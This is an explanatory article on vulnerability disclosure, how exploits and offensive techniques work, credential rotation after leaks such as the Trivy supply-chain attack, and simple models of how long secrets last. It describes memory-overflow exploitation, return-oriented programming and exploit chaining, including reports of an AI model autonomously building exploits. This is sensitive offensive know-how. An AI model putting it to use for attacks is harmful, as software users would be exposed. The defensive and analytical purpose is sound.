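# Vulnerability disclosure and the secrecy of long-lived offensive techniques

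## What are vulnerabilities, exploits and techniques, and what does disclosure mean?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone break its security. Vulnerability disclosure means telling the product's manufacturer, its users or the general public about such a flaw. Some people who find flaws tell nobody. An unreported flaw in a popular phone or browser is valuable to intelligence agencies, spyware companies and criminals, but it loses most of that value once the manufacturer learns of it. People also keep their general methods for finding and exploiting flaws secret, and the leak of a method has quite different consequences from the leak of a single flaw.

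Most software bugs are not vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), which govern the main public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, define a vulnerability by its security impact. A bug counts if it gives an attacker more access, makes the target less available or breaks a security policy in some other way. Insecure default settings also count.

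### The life of one flaw

Suppose a company sells a photo viewer that runs on a few million computers. In 2012 one of its programmers writes the routine that reads the caption stored inside a picture file. The routine reserves 64 bytes of memory for the caption and copies it in without checking that it fits. Ordinary captions fit, so nobody notices the mistake. A longer one runs past the end of the reserved space and overwrites whatever is next to it. That can include the address of the code that the processor will run next, so whoever writes the caption can control what the program does.

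Programmers call this a memory-safety flaw. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out that critical software such as operating systems and browsers is mostly written in C and C++, which leave such checks to the programmer. One of their real cases is very close to the photo viewer example. A routine in the operating system FreeBSD had room for 96 bytes but let through up to 400, and it stayed that way for 17 years. A harmless bug can also become a vulnerability later, as a 2003 mistake in the video library FFmpeg did when someone reorganised the code in 2010.

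In 2024 a security researcher tests the photo viewer by fuzzing, which means feeding it millions of randomly generated picture files and watching for crashes. A file with an overlong caption crashes it, and she works out why. She has found a zero-day, a vulnerability that the vendor (the maker of the product) does not know about or has not yet fixed. Someone else may find the same flaw independently, which is called rediscovery or collision.

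AI models now find and exploit vulnerabilities with little human help. Carlini and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic report that its model Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, found the FreeBSD flaw and wrote a working exploit for it with no human involvement after the initial request. They also report that coworkers without formal security training asked the model to find such flaws in the evening and had a complete exploit the next morning.

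Counts of "zero-days" can differ widely without conflicting, because organizations define the word differently. Google's *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands in a few weeks. Google counts only flaws that attackers used before a patch was public, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. Its analysts can count only the attacks they learn of. Anthropic counts any flaw that the software's developers did not know about, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

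To turn a crash into a break-in, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain an effect the owner did not allow. Here it would be a picture file whose caption takes over the viewer as soon as someone opens it. Building an exploit takes work because modern systems have defences. They will not run a caption as code, so attackers use return-oriented programming, stringing together fragments of instructions already present in the program. Modern systems also shuffle where things lie in memory, so an attacker may need a second flaw that reveals the layout before they can use the first. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen examples in which Mythos Preview chained two, three or four flaws to take full control of a Linux machine. Human developers took a median of 22 days to turn an exploitable flaw into a working exploit, according to *Zero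 Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart for the research organisation RAND.

*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes what should ideally happen after the researcher in the story reports the flaw. The guide comes from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled such reports since 1988. The vendor verifies the report, acknowledges it quickly and says when a patch will be ready. The researcher agrees to publish on the same day, and she may test the patch beforehand. Both sides draft advisories, which are public notices that describe the flaw and explain how to get the fix, and exchange them for comment. An embargo is the period in which those who know about the flaw agree not to publish.

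During the embargo the flaw usually receives a CVE identifier, a unique label that ensures everyone is referring to the same flaw. The FreeBSD flaw is CVE-2026-4747. An organisation authorised by the CVE Program, often the vendor itself, assigns the label. It is not allowed to assign one to a flaw that nobody expects to make public, so the CVE catalogue lists vulnerabilities that somebody chose to disclose. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) counted 418,263 records in the catalogue. These records do not include stockpiles, which are sets of undisclosed vulnerabilities or exploits that someone keeps for later use.

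The patch is a line that compares the length of the caption with the space available. In open-source software, where anyone can read the code, outsiders may see such a line before users can install it. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) describes how developers of the browser Firefox kept the bug report private but put the patch into a public code repository, and only later moved it into the release branches and shipped a security update.

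A patch protects only the machines on which it is installed. CERT/CC distinguishes a product from its instances, the copies on individual machines. The vendor repairs the product, but somebody else usually has to repair each instance. The time between a fix's release and its installation is the patch gap. The gap is dangerous because an attacker can compare the old version of the photo viewer with the new one, see the added length check and infer what was missing. Carlini and colleagues call the patch "a roadmap to the bug" and attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to N-days, flaws that are public and patched but still open on machines without the patch. The gap can be short for a web service, because the operator updates its own servers. Some internet-connected appliances need new firmware or have to be replaced, and CERT/CC does not expect either to happen quickly, if at all.

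Every date in the photo viewer's history is known because the example is invented, but the dates for real vulnerabilities are mostly missing. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy started from a 2015 framework that names nine dates, from the introduction of a flaw to the installation of its fix, and searched open records for similar dates on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They could date the public disclosure of 98% of them, but found dated evidence of a patch for only 15.7%. Many of the rest surely have patches whose dates were not recorded. They found no vendor notification date for any of the vulnerabilities. Estimates of how long flaws stay secret therefore rest on whatever smaller collections researchers could assemble, and deserve some caution.

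### Three kinds of secret

An organisation that breaks into computers, or tests whether others can, has several sorts of thing to hide.

The simplest secret is a password or a cryptographic key. If it leaks, the owner changes it, usually without outside help. Changing it after a leak or on a schedule is called rotation. The old one then stops working, though the thief still knows whatever they read before the change.

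A leaked vulnerability or exploit is harder to recover from than a leaked key, and how hard depends on whether one is the attacker or a user of the software. Suppose an intelligence agency has been using the photo-viewer flaw and its exploit leaks. The vendor learns of the flaw and writes a patch, and the exploit stops working on each machine that gets it. The agency loses money and perhaps some access, but it can carry on with another exploit that it has stockpiled, finds or buys. In that sense an exploit is a replaceable secret, like a key. The photo viewer's users have no such substitute, and they are exposed until the vendor has written the patch and they have installed it. The most the agency can do for them is tell the vendor at once.

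A technique is a general method for finding or exploiting many vulnerabilities, or for breaking many ciphers. Fuzzing and return-oriented programming are both public techniques. If an agency had instead invented fuzzing and kept it secret, a thief who stole it could use it on the photo viewer, on a browser, or on programs that nobody had yet written. Vendors could patch each flaw he found, but he would go on to find others, because no one could take the method away from him. A durable secret is one that stays useful for years and that its holder cannot withdraw from those who learn it.

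Vendors can still make a known technique less productive by using it on their own software first and by building in defences against it, though these leave gaps. One standard defence against overlong input puts a check value next to the reserved memory, so that an overflow changes the value and the program can detect it. Carlini and colleagues explain that the compiler left the check value out of the FreeBSD routine because its settings added one only beside memory declared as text, and the programmer had declared this memory as numbers. FreeBSD also did not randomise the location of its core code, so standard return-oriented programming was enough for the exploit.

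The line between an exploit and a technique is not sharp. Anyone who studies a leaked exploit may learn how its author got past a particular defence, and patching the flaw it used does not remove that knowledge.

### What a finder can do

CERT/CC reduces disclosure to two questions that everyone who knows of a flaw keeps asking: what should I do about it, and who else needs to know and when? A finder can answer these questions in roughly five ways.

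Someone who finds a vulnerability can keep silent, often because she is busy or considers the code somebody else's problem. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* also gives a more deliberate reason, the hope that attackers will not discover a flaw if nobody publishes it. Some vendors share that hope and want to avoid bad press as well. It is hard to tell how often attackers do miss such flaws, because the flaws are by definition out of view.

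Someone who finds a vulnerability can sell it. Some vendors pay for reports through bug bounties and fix the vulnerabilities. Brokers buy exploits to resell them, so a patch destroys the value of what they sell. Their customers include government agencies and spyware firms, which build exploits into products for breaking into phones. Ablon and Bogart found that labour explains little of an exploit's price, and that its value to the buyer and short supply explain more. One research firm told them that it charged three to five times the prices published by the broker Zerodium.

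She can use the flaw herself, or work for someone who does. Intelligence agencies want information and continued access, criminals mostly want money, and spyware firms want a product that works on the customer's next target. All of them need the vendor to remain unaware of the flaw. Google could attribute 42 of the 90 zero-days it counted for 2025. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* reports that spyware firms were the first to exploit 15 of these and states the first to exploit 12. (The Record gives 18 for spyware firms, including likely cases.) Because more than half of the 90 are unattributed, the ranking is weak evidence about who attacks most. Some governments use a formal procedure, called an equities process, to decide whether to keep a flaw or report it.

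In coordinated disclosure, she tells the vendor privately first and publishes after a fix or a deadline, as the researcher in the story did. According to TechTarget's *vulnerability disclosure*, vendors would rather have nothing public before the patch, users want the patch soon, and researchers want a quick fix so that they can publish. The deadline, which varies between organisations, keeps the vendor from delaying forever. An older name for the practice is "responsible disclosure", which CERT/CC avoids because vendors and finders disagree about what is irresponsible. Vendors say it is irresponsible to publish without a patch, and finders say it is irresponsible to patch slowly. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* also warns that a leak becomes more likely as more parties are involved and as the embargo gets longer.

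Maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, also worry about the number of reports. Carlini and colleagues had professionals check each serious finding before reporting it, to avoid overloading maintainers. By April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the team had found with Mythos Preview. The team attributes this to the length of its own checking process.

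Finally, she can publish everything at once, often including code that demonstrates the attack. Supporters of full disclosure argue that users can then protect themselves and put pressure on the vendor, and that other researchers can check the claim. But attackers can also use what she publishes. Bilge and Dumitraş, whose results Bonhomme and Dulaunoy summarise, studied 18 flaws that attackers had been using before disclosure, and found that the volume of attacks rose by up to five orders of magnitude afterwards. The sample is small. The result also concerns disclosure in general, so it counts against careless timing of any kind and not only against full disclosure.

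Disclosure can be partial. A finder can announce the flaw and how to guard against it but withhold the technical details, which slows attackers down while the vendor works on a fix. Carlini and colleagues revealed even less about many of their findings. They published only a cryptographic hash of each report, a short string computed from the text, from which nobody can reconstruct it. Once a report is public, anyone can compute its hash and check that it matches the published one, which confirms that the team had the report when it published the hash.

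Coordinated disclosure depends on someone being able to issue a fix, and for a technique there may be no such person. CERT/CC ran into this problem with machine learning classifiers trained by gradient descent, a standard training method. An attacker can make these classifiers misjudge an input by altering it in the right way, and the weakness belongs to the whole class of systems. CERT/CC could not work out whom to notify, because the people who defined the algorithm had not deployed the vulnerable products and there was no practical way to identify all the developers who had. A researcher with a new technique for breaking software is in a similar position, because she can warn some vendors early but none of them can eliminate the technique with a patch.

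## How can an organisation keep secrets when some of them leak?

An organisation that cannot prevent every leak can still limit the damage by basing its security on a few secrets that it can change, and changing them. Auguste Kerckhoffs set out this idea for military ciphers in 1883. A cipher has a method, which scrambles the message, and a key, a short value that the sender and recipient share and feed into the method. *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* gives Kerckhoffs's six requirements for a good military cipher in English. The second is that the system should not require secrecy and may fall into enemy hands without causing problems. The third is that the correspondents should be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will.

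Cryptographers call the second requirement Kerckhoffs's principle. Petitcolas, in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, defines it to mean that security must lie only in the choice of keys, and that everything else should count as public knowledge. The less famous third requirement explains why the key is the right thing to keep secret. If a key leaks, an army only has to send out a new one, rather than invent another method and retrain everyone who uses it, as it would if the method leaked.

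The cryptographer Bruce Schneier made the modern version of this argument in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. He pointed out that a method which has to stay secret is really part of the key, and a bad key, because anyone who wants to run separate networks must then change the method as well (Schneier, 2002). He later added that algorithms "make terrible secrets", while keys are short and easy to transfer and change (Schneier, 2004).

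Schneier did not think Kerckhoffs's principle settles every case. Airline security depends on dozens of secrets, such as screening procedures and the design of the cockpit door, and nobody can reduce these to a single key. He also noted that the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, historically kept its cryptographic details secret even though its systems did not need that secrecy, because it did not want its Cold War opponents to benefit from its expertise. The principle is advice about designing a system, so it offers little help when the secret is the expertise itself.

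### How long a key should live

If keys are easy to change, their owner can change them before anything goes wrong. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft revision of the American standards agency's guide SP 800-57, suggests a cryptoperiod for each type of key, meaning how long its owner may use it. A private key for signing documents gets one to three years, and a private key for logging in gets one to two. A key that encrypts heavy traffic gets about a day or a week, but one that encrypts less data may last up to two years. Owners use some keys for a single transaction and then destroy them.

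A busy link needs a new encryption key sooner than a quiet one, mainly because anyone who steals the key can read everything encrypted with it. For stored data, NIST recommends limiting how much data each key encrypts, for example to a single file or disk sector, instead of how long the key is used.

After changing an encryption key, an organisation may have to keep the old one to read messages already encrypted with it. NIST therefore sets separate periods for encrypting and decrypting with a key, and suggests that for data in transit, decryption may continue for up to three years after the encryption period ends. A thief who takes the old key during those years can still read the old messages.

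### A simple model of replacement

Replacing a leaked secret limits how long a thief can use it. Suppose a secret leaks at random times, twice a year on average, and a thief can use it until the owner replaces it. On average, 182.5 days pass between a replacement and the next leak. If the owner takes 10 days to notice the leak and 2 more to replace the secret, a full cycle averages 194.5 days, and the thief has access for 12 of them, or about 6% of the time.

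An owner who never notices leaks can change the secret on a schedule instead. Call the leak rate $\lambda$ and the time between changes $T$. A secret of age $t$ has leaked with probability $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, and averaging this over the life of the secret gives the share of time for which a thief can use it:

$$1 - \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}$$

With two leaks a year and a change every 30 days, this comes to about 8%. Varying the assumptions gives the following.

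| What the owner does | Share of time a thief can use the secret |
| --- | --- |
| Notices in 10 days, replaces in 2 | 6.2% |
| Notices in 10 days, replaces at once | 5.2% |
| Notices in 5 days, replaces in 2 | 3.7% |
| Notices at once, replaces in 2 days | 1.1% |
| Never notices, changes it every 7 days | 1.9% |
| Never notices, changes it every 30 days | 7.8% |
| Never notices, changes it every year | 57% |
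| Notices in 10 days, replaces in 2, and also changes it every 30 days | about 5% |

Noticing a leak a day sooner cuts the thief's access by exactly as much as replacing the secret a day sooner. There is more time to save on noticing in this example only because it takes five times as long. Ten days to notice is optimistic for many leaks, since a thief who copies a password leaves the original where it was. If noticing takes 100 days, the thief has access about 36% of the time, and the owner would do much better to change the secret every month without looking for leaks at all. Scheduled changes also limit how long a thief can use a leak that nobody notices.

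Several of NIST's lifetimes of one or two years assume that the key sits in a device that meets its security standard for cryptographic hardware and software. Such a key should leak far less often than twice a year, the rate behind the yearly figure of 57%. If it leaks once a century and leaks go undetected, replacing it every two years means a thief holds a working key about 1% of the time. A long lifetime is therefore reasonable for a key that rarely leaves a protected device, but a poor choice for a password that forty people have shared in a chat.

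The model has two practical limitations. It measures days rather than damage, so it offers little reassurance to the owner of a database that a thief can copy in an hour. It also assumes that replacing a secret makes the old one useless, even to someone trying to get the new one.

### Enigma's keys

Germany's armed forces used replaceable secrets on a large scale in the Second World War. Their Enigma cipher machine scrambled letters by passing current through a set of rotors. German planners accepted that the enemy might capture a machine, so they relied on keeping its settings secret: which rotors to use and in what order, how to set the ring on each, and which letters to connect by cable on the front panel. Operators took the settings from printed lists and changed most of them daily. A captured list was useful only until it expired, and for days that no captured list covered, the British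 codebreakers at Bletchley Park had to work out the settings afresh.

On 1 February 1942 the U-boats in the Atlantic also changed their machine, to a version of Enigma with a fourth rotor, and Bletchley Park lost most of their traffic for about ten months. The German navy had not discovered that the British were reading its messages. Its own inquiries had found Enigma secure, and Britain kept its success secret for decades. In the model's terms, the unscheduled change helped the navy even though it never noticed the leak.

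The codebreakers could read U-boat messages again in December 1942, partly because the U-boats' new four-rotor machines still had to work with older three-rotor ones. In October, British sailors had taken a current codebook for weather reports from the sinking U-559. The U-boats sent those reports with the fourth rotor in a position that made the new machine behave like the old one, so that weather stations with three-rotor machines could read them. Bletchley Park could therefore attack the reports with the equipment it already had. Once it had the three-rotor settings for a day, it had only 26 positions of the fourth rotor left to try.

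### Why owners leave leaked secrets in place

Most organisations that write software lack the central control over passwords and access keys that the U-boat service had over its machines and lists. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, scans public code on the hosting site GitHub for secrets that programmers have left in the text, and found 28.65 million new ones in 2025. For *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), it also retested credentials it had confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and over 64% still worked in January 2026.

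These percentages should be discounted somewhat. GitGuardian profits from concern about leaks, it can only test credentials for which it has an automatic check, and it concedes in its report that a working credential isn't necessarily dangerous. Some of the 64% presumably open abandoned hobby projects. Even so, ignorance probably doesn't explain most of the delay, because GitGuardian automatically emails the programmer when it finds a secret in public code. It sent 2.5 million such emails in 2025. If an owner reads that email and does nothing for four years, noticing the leak took minutes and nearly all the delay is in replacing the credential. With two leaks a year, the thief in the model then has access 89% of the time.

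According to GitGuardian, organisations leave leaked credentials unchanged because they fear breaking things. Programmers copy a credential into build systems, several code repositories and the settings of other services, and often nobody has a list of the copies. Shai-Hulud 2, an attack in which malicious software packages harvested secrets from thousands of machines, provides some evidence of this copying. GitGuardian analysed the stolen data from 6,943 of the machines and found each working secret in roughly eight places on the same machine. If the owner changes the secret but misses a copy, whatever depends on that copy stops working, whereas leaving the secret alone has no visible effect.

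Replacing only some secrets after a leak can be nearly as bad as replacing none. Aqua Security maintains Trivy, a free security scanner that many companies run automatically whenever they build software. Its *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes how attackers exploited a configuration mistake in late February 2026 and took a privileged access token. The Trivy team announced the incident and changed its credentials on 1 March, but the change was "not fully comprehensive", and the attackers kept access through credentials that still worked.

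On 19 March the attackers used that access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a companion tool, so anyone who requested one of those versions received code that stole their credentials and then ran the normal scan. The team contained the attack about three hours later, although one compromised component remained a risk to users until the next morning. The attackers returned on 22 March, published more malicious files and made internal Aqua code public.

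BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* originally claimed that Aqua had never changed its automation account's token, but later corrected this. Six scheduled jobs in a row had failed between 28 February and 1 March and then recovered, as one would expect if somebody had changed the token and briefly broken whatever relied on it. OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the incident's entry in a public vulnerability database, notes that the team did not revoke all the old credentials at once. For a few days, an attacker with one valid token could have used it to read the replacements for the others. Nobody has confirmed that this happened, but replacement can fail this way even when the owner eventually changes every credential. Revoking all the old credentials before issuing any new ones would close the gap but would lengthen the outage.

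Aqua Security told anyone who might have run the malicious versions to treat every secret those versions could reach as stolen and to change it immediately. Many other organisations therefore had to attempt the same task Aqua had just got wrong.

### Attackers replace what they lose

Attackers also have secrets to protect, but they can easily replace much of what they lose. The malware in the Trivy attack carried the name of TeamPCP, a known criminal group, though Aqua Security notes that the label could be a false flag. It sent what it stole to a web address that closely resembled Aqua's own. If that address stopped working, it could create a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and upload the stolen data there, encrypted. On programmers' own machines, it also installed a small program that regularly checked a page on a blockchain-based hosting service for something to download.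 On 20 March the page pointed to a joke video, and by 22 March it was serving new malware. The hosting service disabled the page that evening.

Attackers expect to lose web addresses, servers and throwaway accounts, and prepare substitutes in advance, much as a cipher clerk does with keys. Exploits are harder to replace. To break into a phone, a spyware company usually needs an exploit chain, several exploits that each get past one layer of defence. When the phone's manufacturer patches one of the flaws, the chain breaks and the company has to replace the broken exploit or the whole chain. Google's threat analysts argued in *Buying Spying* (2024) that each such discovery takes up the companies' development time and keeps them from delivering what their customers have paid for.

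Spyware firms do seem to replace the exploit chains that manufacturers break. Google found that these firms were the first to exploit 15 zero-days in 2025. Those flaws had no patch at the time, so they could not have been left over from chains that manufacturers had already broken. Google's yearly totals for all attackers also show no sign that the supply is running out, but they don't measure how many firms failed to find a replacement or how long the others went without a product.

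A firm with a spare exploit chain can switch as soon as the old one fails, but a firm without one has to find a new flaw and then, typically, spend weeks building the exploit. If AI models can routinely build exploits overnight, as Mythos Preview did for some flaws, a small stock of spares becomes less of a handicap. Attackers also learn of their loss when a patch is made public, an advantage that the owner of a stolen password lacks.

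### Three conditions for replacement

Replacement restores protection when the owner notices the leak, a substitute exists, and the old secret becomes worthless.

Noticing a leak is the condition that an owner can most easily do without, because the owner can replace secrets on a schedule even if nobody has seen a leak. Web certificates, which prove a site's identity to a browser, expire automatically on a set date. In joint research with Google, GitGuardian matched 4.5% of a million leaked private keys to trusted certificates. About half of the matched keys had a valid certificate when they leaked, but by September 2025 only 2,600 of the certificates were still valid. Some owners may have revoked theirs, but expiry alone would account for most of the drop. A password with no expiry date keeps working until someone changes or disables it.

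Some kinds of secret cannot be replaced after they leak, however much effort an organisation makes. *Homeland Insecurity* (2002), Charles Mann's profile of Schneier, gives the example of a stolen thumbprint in a country that has put thumbprints on its identity cards. A bank can replace a stolen credit card with one that has a new number, but "this is your thumb", as Schneier put it, and nobody can issue a new one.

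The condition that owners most often overlook is making the leaked secret worthless. Taking a leak offline does not make it worthless. GitGuardian found thousands of private servers that their owners had accidentally left open to the internet. About 18% of one type went offline within weeks, but in several cases the passwords on them kept working. Nobody can cancel a leaked exploit the way an owner can cancel a password, and the NSA's exploits kept working on unpatched machines after a group called the Shadow Brokers published them in 2017.

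## Why can a technique not be replaced once it is known?

If an intelligence agency had invented return-oriented programming and kept it secret, and a thief had then copied its notes, the agency would have struggled to meet any of the three conditions for replacement.

The technique defeats W⊕X, which lets a program write to a piece of memory or run code from it, but never both. This defence stops the photo viewer from running a caption as code, but the viewer's own code has to stay runnable, and *Return-Oriented Programming*, by Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues, explains how to misuse it. The viewer's code contains many short sequences that end in a "return", an instruction that makes the processor look up in memory where to go next. An attacker who controls that part of memory can leave a list of sequences there for the processor to work through. On Intel-type processors, the attacker can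 even start in the middle of an instruction and get a sequence that no programmer wrote. Roemer and colleagues showed that the sequences in one standard library are enough to carry out any computation.

The agency might never notice the theft. If it later caught a rival using the method, it could not easily tell whether the rival had stolen it or invented it.

A substitute would be another way past the same defence, and the agency cannot simply order one. Roemer and colleagues concede, however, that an older method usually works as well. In that method, which a researcher named McDonald demonstrated in 1999, the attacker calls an existing function to switch off the protection for one region of memory, then runs his own code there. It failed on the iPhone and one model of voting machine because the attacker could not switch off the protection. As with a leaked exploit, even a good substitute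 would help only the agency, not the people whose computers the thief could attack.

Defenders could make the stolen technique worthless only by protecting every program on which it works. Some proposed defences against return-oriented programming depend on the attacker's use of return instructions, but in 2010 researchers presented a variant that uses none. By 2011 researchers had also extended the technique from Intel's processors to at least five other designs. Roemer and colleagues recommend control-flow integrity, in which a program checks each jump against the routes its programmer intended. Processor makers have since built some checks of this kind into hardware, but these protect only newer machines running software that uses them. The exploit that Mythos Preview wrote for FreeBSD in 2026 still relied on return-oriented programming, 19 years after the technique was published.

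### Four ways to lose a technique

An organisation can lose a technique if its own people reveal it, someone steals it, others see it in use, or somebody else works it out.

Insiders reveal secrets both by accident and on purpose. The law professor Peter Swire, who served on a White House review of surveillance after Edward Snowden's leaks, notes in Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* that contractors looking for their next job often list the names of classified programmes on LinkedIn. For deliberate leaks, *Suspicious conspiracy theories* cites the philosopher Charles Pigden's test that a conspiracy is "defectible" if its members risk little and gain much by betraying it. Techniques for breaking software do badly on this test, because someone who leaves an agency with a method for finding flaws can sell the exploits it produces without revealing the method.

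A thief doesn't need a disloyal employee, only one badly protected computer on which somebody has written the method down.

Using a technique exposes it because the agency has to run something on its target's machine. Swire contrasts this with Cold War listening posts, which sat outside Soviet territory and gave no clue to the people they overheard. His earlier model, described in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), used a variable L for how much an attacker learns from each attack. For a secret technique the roles are reversed, and L is how much the target learns. A competent analyst would learn a great deal from a picture file with a list of code addresses where its caption should be.

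The holder of a secret technique has less control over rediscovery than over the other ways it can become known. A programmer known as Solar Designer proposed reusing a program's own code in 1997. Over the next few years, others chained functions together and added short instruction sequences. Krahmer used short sequences alone in 2005, and the general method followed in 2007. These people built on each other's published work, so they did not make their discoveries independently. Still, an agency that had the whole technique in 1997 would have had it to itself for about ten years at most, even if nothing had leaked.

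Rediscovery also becomes more likely once people know there is something to find. The Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, observed in a report on secrecy that nobody had ever kept the truly important discoveries secret, and gave as an example the discovery that an atomic bomb can be made to work. A physicist who knows the bomb can work no longer has to wonder whether trying to build one is a waste of time. The board also noted that Britain and China soon had hydrogen weapons too, despite elaborate American and Soviet secrecy.

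PentesterLab (2026), a company that trains security testers, describes two recent cases. After researchers mentioned a flaw in Fastjson, a widely used data-handling library, other people had working exploits before the researchers published the full details. Something similar happened with a flaw in the website software WordPress. PentesterLab thinks AI models have made this kind of reconstruction much easier, because a model can read a patch in seconds and asking again after a wrong answer takes almost no effort. Two cases cannot show how often a hint leads to an exploit, and nobody writes up the hints that don't. Both cases also concern single flaws, where a patch or a product name narrows the search far more than "we have a new technique" would.

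### A model of how long the secret lasts

Suppose that $N$ people know a technique and that each of them lets it out at a rate of $p$ a year. Theft counts towards $p$ here, on the assumption that each extra person means one more computer to steal from. Outsiders rediscover the technique at a rate of $r$ a year, and use exposes it at a rate of $u$. The total loss rate and the half-life, the time by which the holder has an even chance of having lost the secret, are

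$$\lambda = Np + r + u, \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

With 200 people, $p = 0.0001$, $r = 0.03$ and $u = 0.02$, the loss rate is 0.07 a year and the half-life is about 10 years. These numbers are only illustrative. Researchers have measured rediscovery for some collections of single flaws, but estimates for techniques are mostly guesswork. The table changes one or two values at a time.

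| Case | Loss rate per year | Half-life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 people, $r = 0.03$, $u = 0.02$ | 0.070 | 9.9 years |
| 20 people | 0.052 | 13.3 years |
| 2,000 people | 0.250 | 2.8 years |
| 200 people, never used | 0.050 | 13.9 years |
| 200 people, $r = 0.5$ | 0.540 | 1.3 years |
| 20 people, $r = 0.5$ | 0.522 | 1.3 years |

In the starting case, rediscovery accounts for 43% of losses, and people and use account for 29% each, so reducing any of the three helps. If $r$ rises to 0.5, rediscovery accounts for 93%, and cutting the number of people who know the secret by nine-tenths adds only about two weeks to the half-life.

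The model treats the terms as independent, but they aren't quite. A target who notices a strange attack and talks about it gives everyone else a hint, so heavier use raises $r$ as well as $u$. The model also counts a technique as lost when one outsider has it, although the holder can keep using it against anyone who hasn't learned to stop it.

### How often people leak

The best-known attempt to estimate $p$ is in Grimes (2016), *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, a paper on how long a conspiracy such as a faked moon landing could stay secret. Grimes used three exposed scandals: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated, and the FBI laboratory's misleading forensic evidence. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the scandal came out, and solved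 for $p$. PRISM lasted about six years at an agency with 30,000 staff, which gives 0.000004 per person per year. Tuskegee gives almost the same figure. The FBI case, with 500 staff over six years, gives 0.000245, about 60 times as much.

The 0.0001 in the example lies inside this range. Across the range, the example's half-life falls from 13.6 years to 7, which is tolerable. The uncertainty is much worse for a holder who wants to be nearly sure of secrecy. To keep the chance of an insider leak below 5% for ten years, at most 1,257 people can know the technique under the lowest estimate, and about 21 under the highest.

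Three days after publication, a reader posting as nmrqip pointed out an error (*Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, 2016). For groups that shrink as members die, some of Grimes's curves showed the probability of exposure falling over time, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. His *Correction* (2016) adds up the risk over the whole period instead of applying the final year's rate throughout. The estimates of $p$ do not change, because they assume a group of constant size.

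The corrected method matters for techniques because people who change jobs take their knowledge with them. Suppose a team of 50 replaces ten members a year. After 15 years, 200 people know the technique. If each has a $p = 0.0001$ chance of leaking it per year, the chance that it has leaked by then is about 17%. Counting only the 50 current members would give 7%.

The objections to the data are harder to answer. Another commenter on the paper argued that nobody can get a general value of $p$ from three cases when the value for one is over 50 times the values for the others. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, adds that Grimes sampled only secrets that came out, which makes $p$ too high if many others never do. He also objects that Grimes counted whole institutions when compartments may have kept the secret to a few people, which would make $p$ too low. If 300 people at the NSA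 knew about PRISM rather than 30,000, $p$ is 100 times higher. Grimes acknowledges both problems and chose large values of $N$ to get a lower bound on $p$. Anyone who counts only the people who know a technique should therefore not multiply that count by Grimes's lowest $p$.

Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret. In 2006 an AT&T technician, Mark Klein, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and little happened until Snowden produced documents seven years later. This objection seems weaker for techniques, because a programmer who hears how one works can try it instead of having to decide, as a journalist does, whether to believe the source.

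### Do secrets still last as long?

Swire's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (2015), a paper for the think tank New America, argues that secrets which would once have lasted 25 or 50 years are increasingly likely to leak. Some of the trends he describes raise $p$ in the model. Agencies rely more on contractors with little loyalty to them, and on technologists who distrust secrecy. A leader at a large Silicon Valley company told Swire that more than 90% of its employees would call Snowden a whistleblower, while none of the many intelligence officials he spoke to did. Agencies also now break into the same phones and programs that ordinary citizens use, which gives staff a new reason to think the public should know.

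Other changes raise $u$. Break-ins have partly replaced passive listening, and outsiders have become better at piecing together small clues, as amateur astronomers do when they track spy satellites.

These mechanisms are plausible, but it is hard to tell how much the half-life has fallen. Swire's preview at Just Security leads with the 2015 breach at the Office of Personnel Management, in which hackers took records on 22 million people. The breach shows how easily someone can copy a large database, but it is little evidence of how long a method lasts. A Defense Science Board task force was already pessimistic in 1970. It guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised against counting on more than one year for anything vital. With a constant loss rate, an average of five years means a half-life of about three and a half years.

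Part of the disagreement is about who learns a secret. The task force asked when potential enemies would learn it, while Swire is mostly concerned with its appearance on the front page. He himself notes that Soviet spies passed secrets to the other side rather than to the public. A rival can therefore have a technique for years while its owner, seeing nothing in the press, believes it is still secret.

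### What protection costs

Telling fewer people lowers $N$. RAND's *Defining a New Paradigm for Government Secrecy* (2015) describes how the American government once typed up its secrets, recorded how many copies of the most sensitive ones existed and locked them in safes, so it could fairly easily tell who had access. Restricting access also slows work. The Defense Science Board complained that classification stifles criticism and review, and reported that America's lead in microwave electronics and computing grew greatly after the government released its wartime research in 1946.

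Compartments let many people work on a project while few know all of it. An operator can run a tool without learning how it gets past a defence. The Board thought that such restrictions were more likely than not to seriously impede difficult technical programmes. A technique that can be explained in one paragraph is also hard to divide among compartments, and anyone who steals the tool can take it apart to learn the technique.

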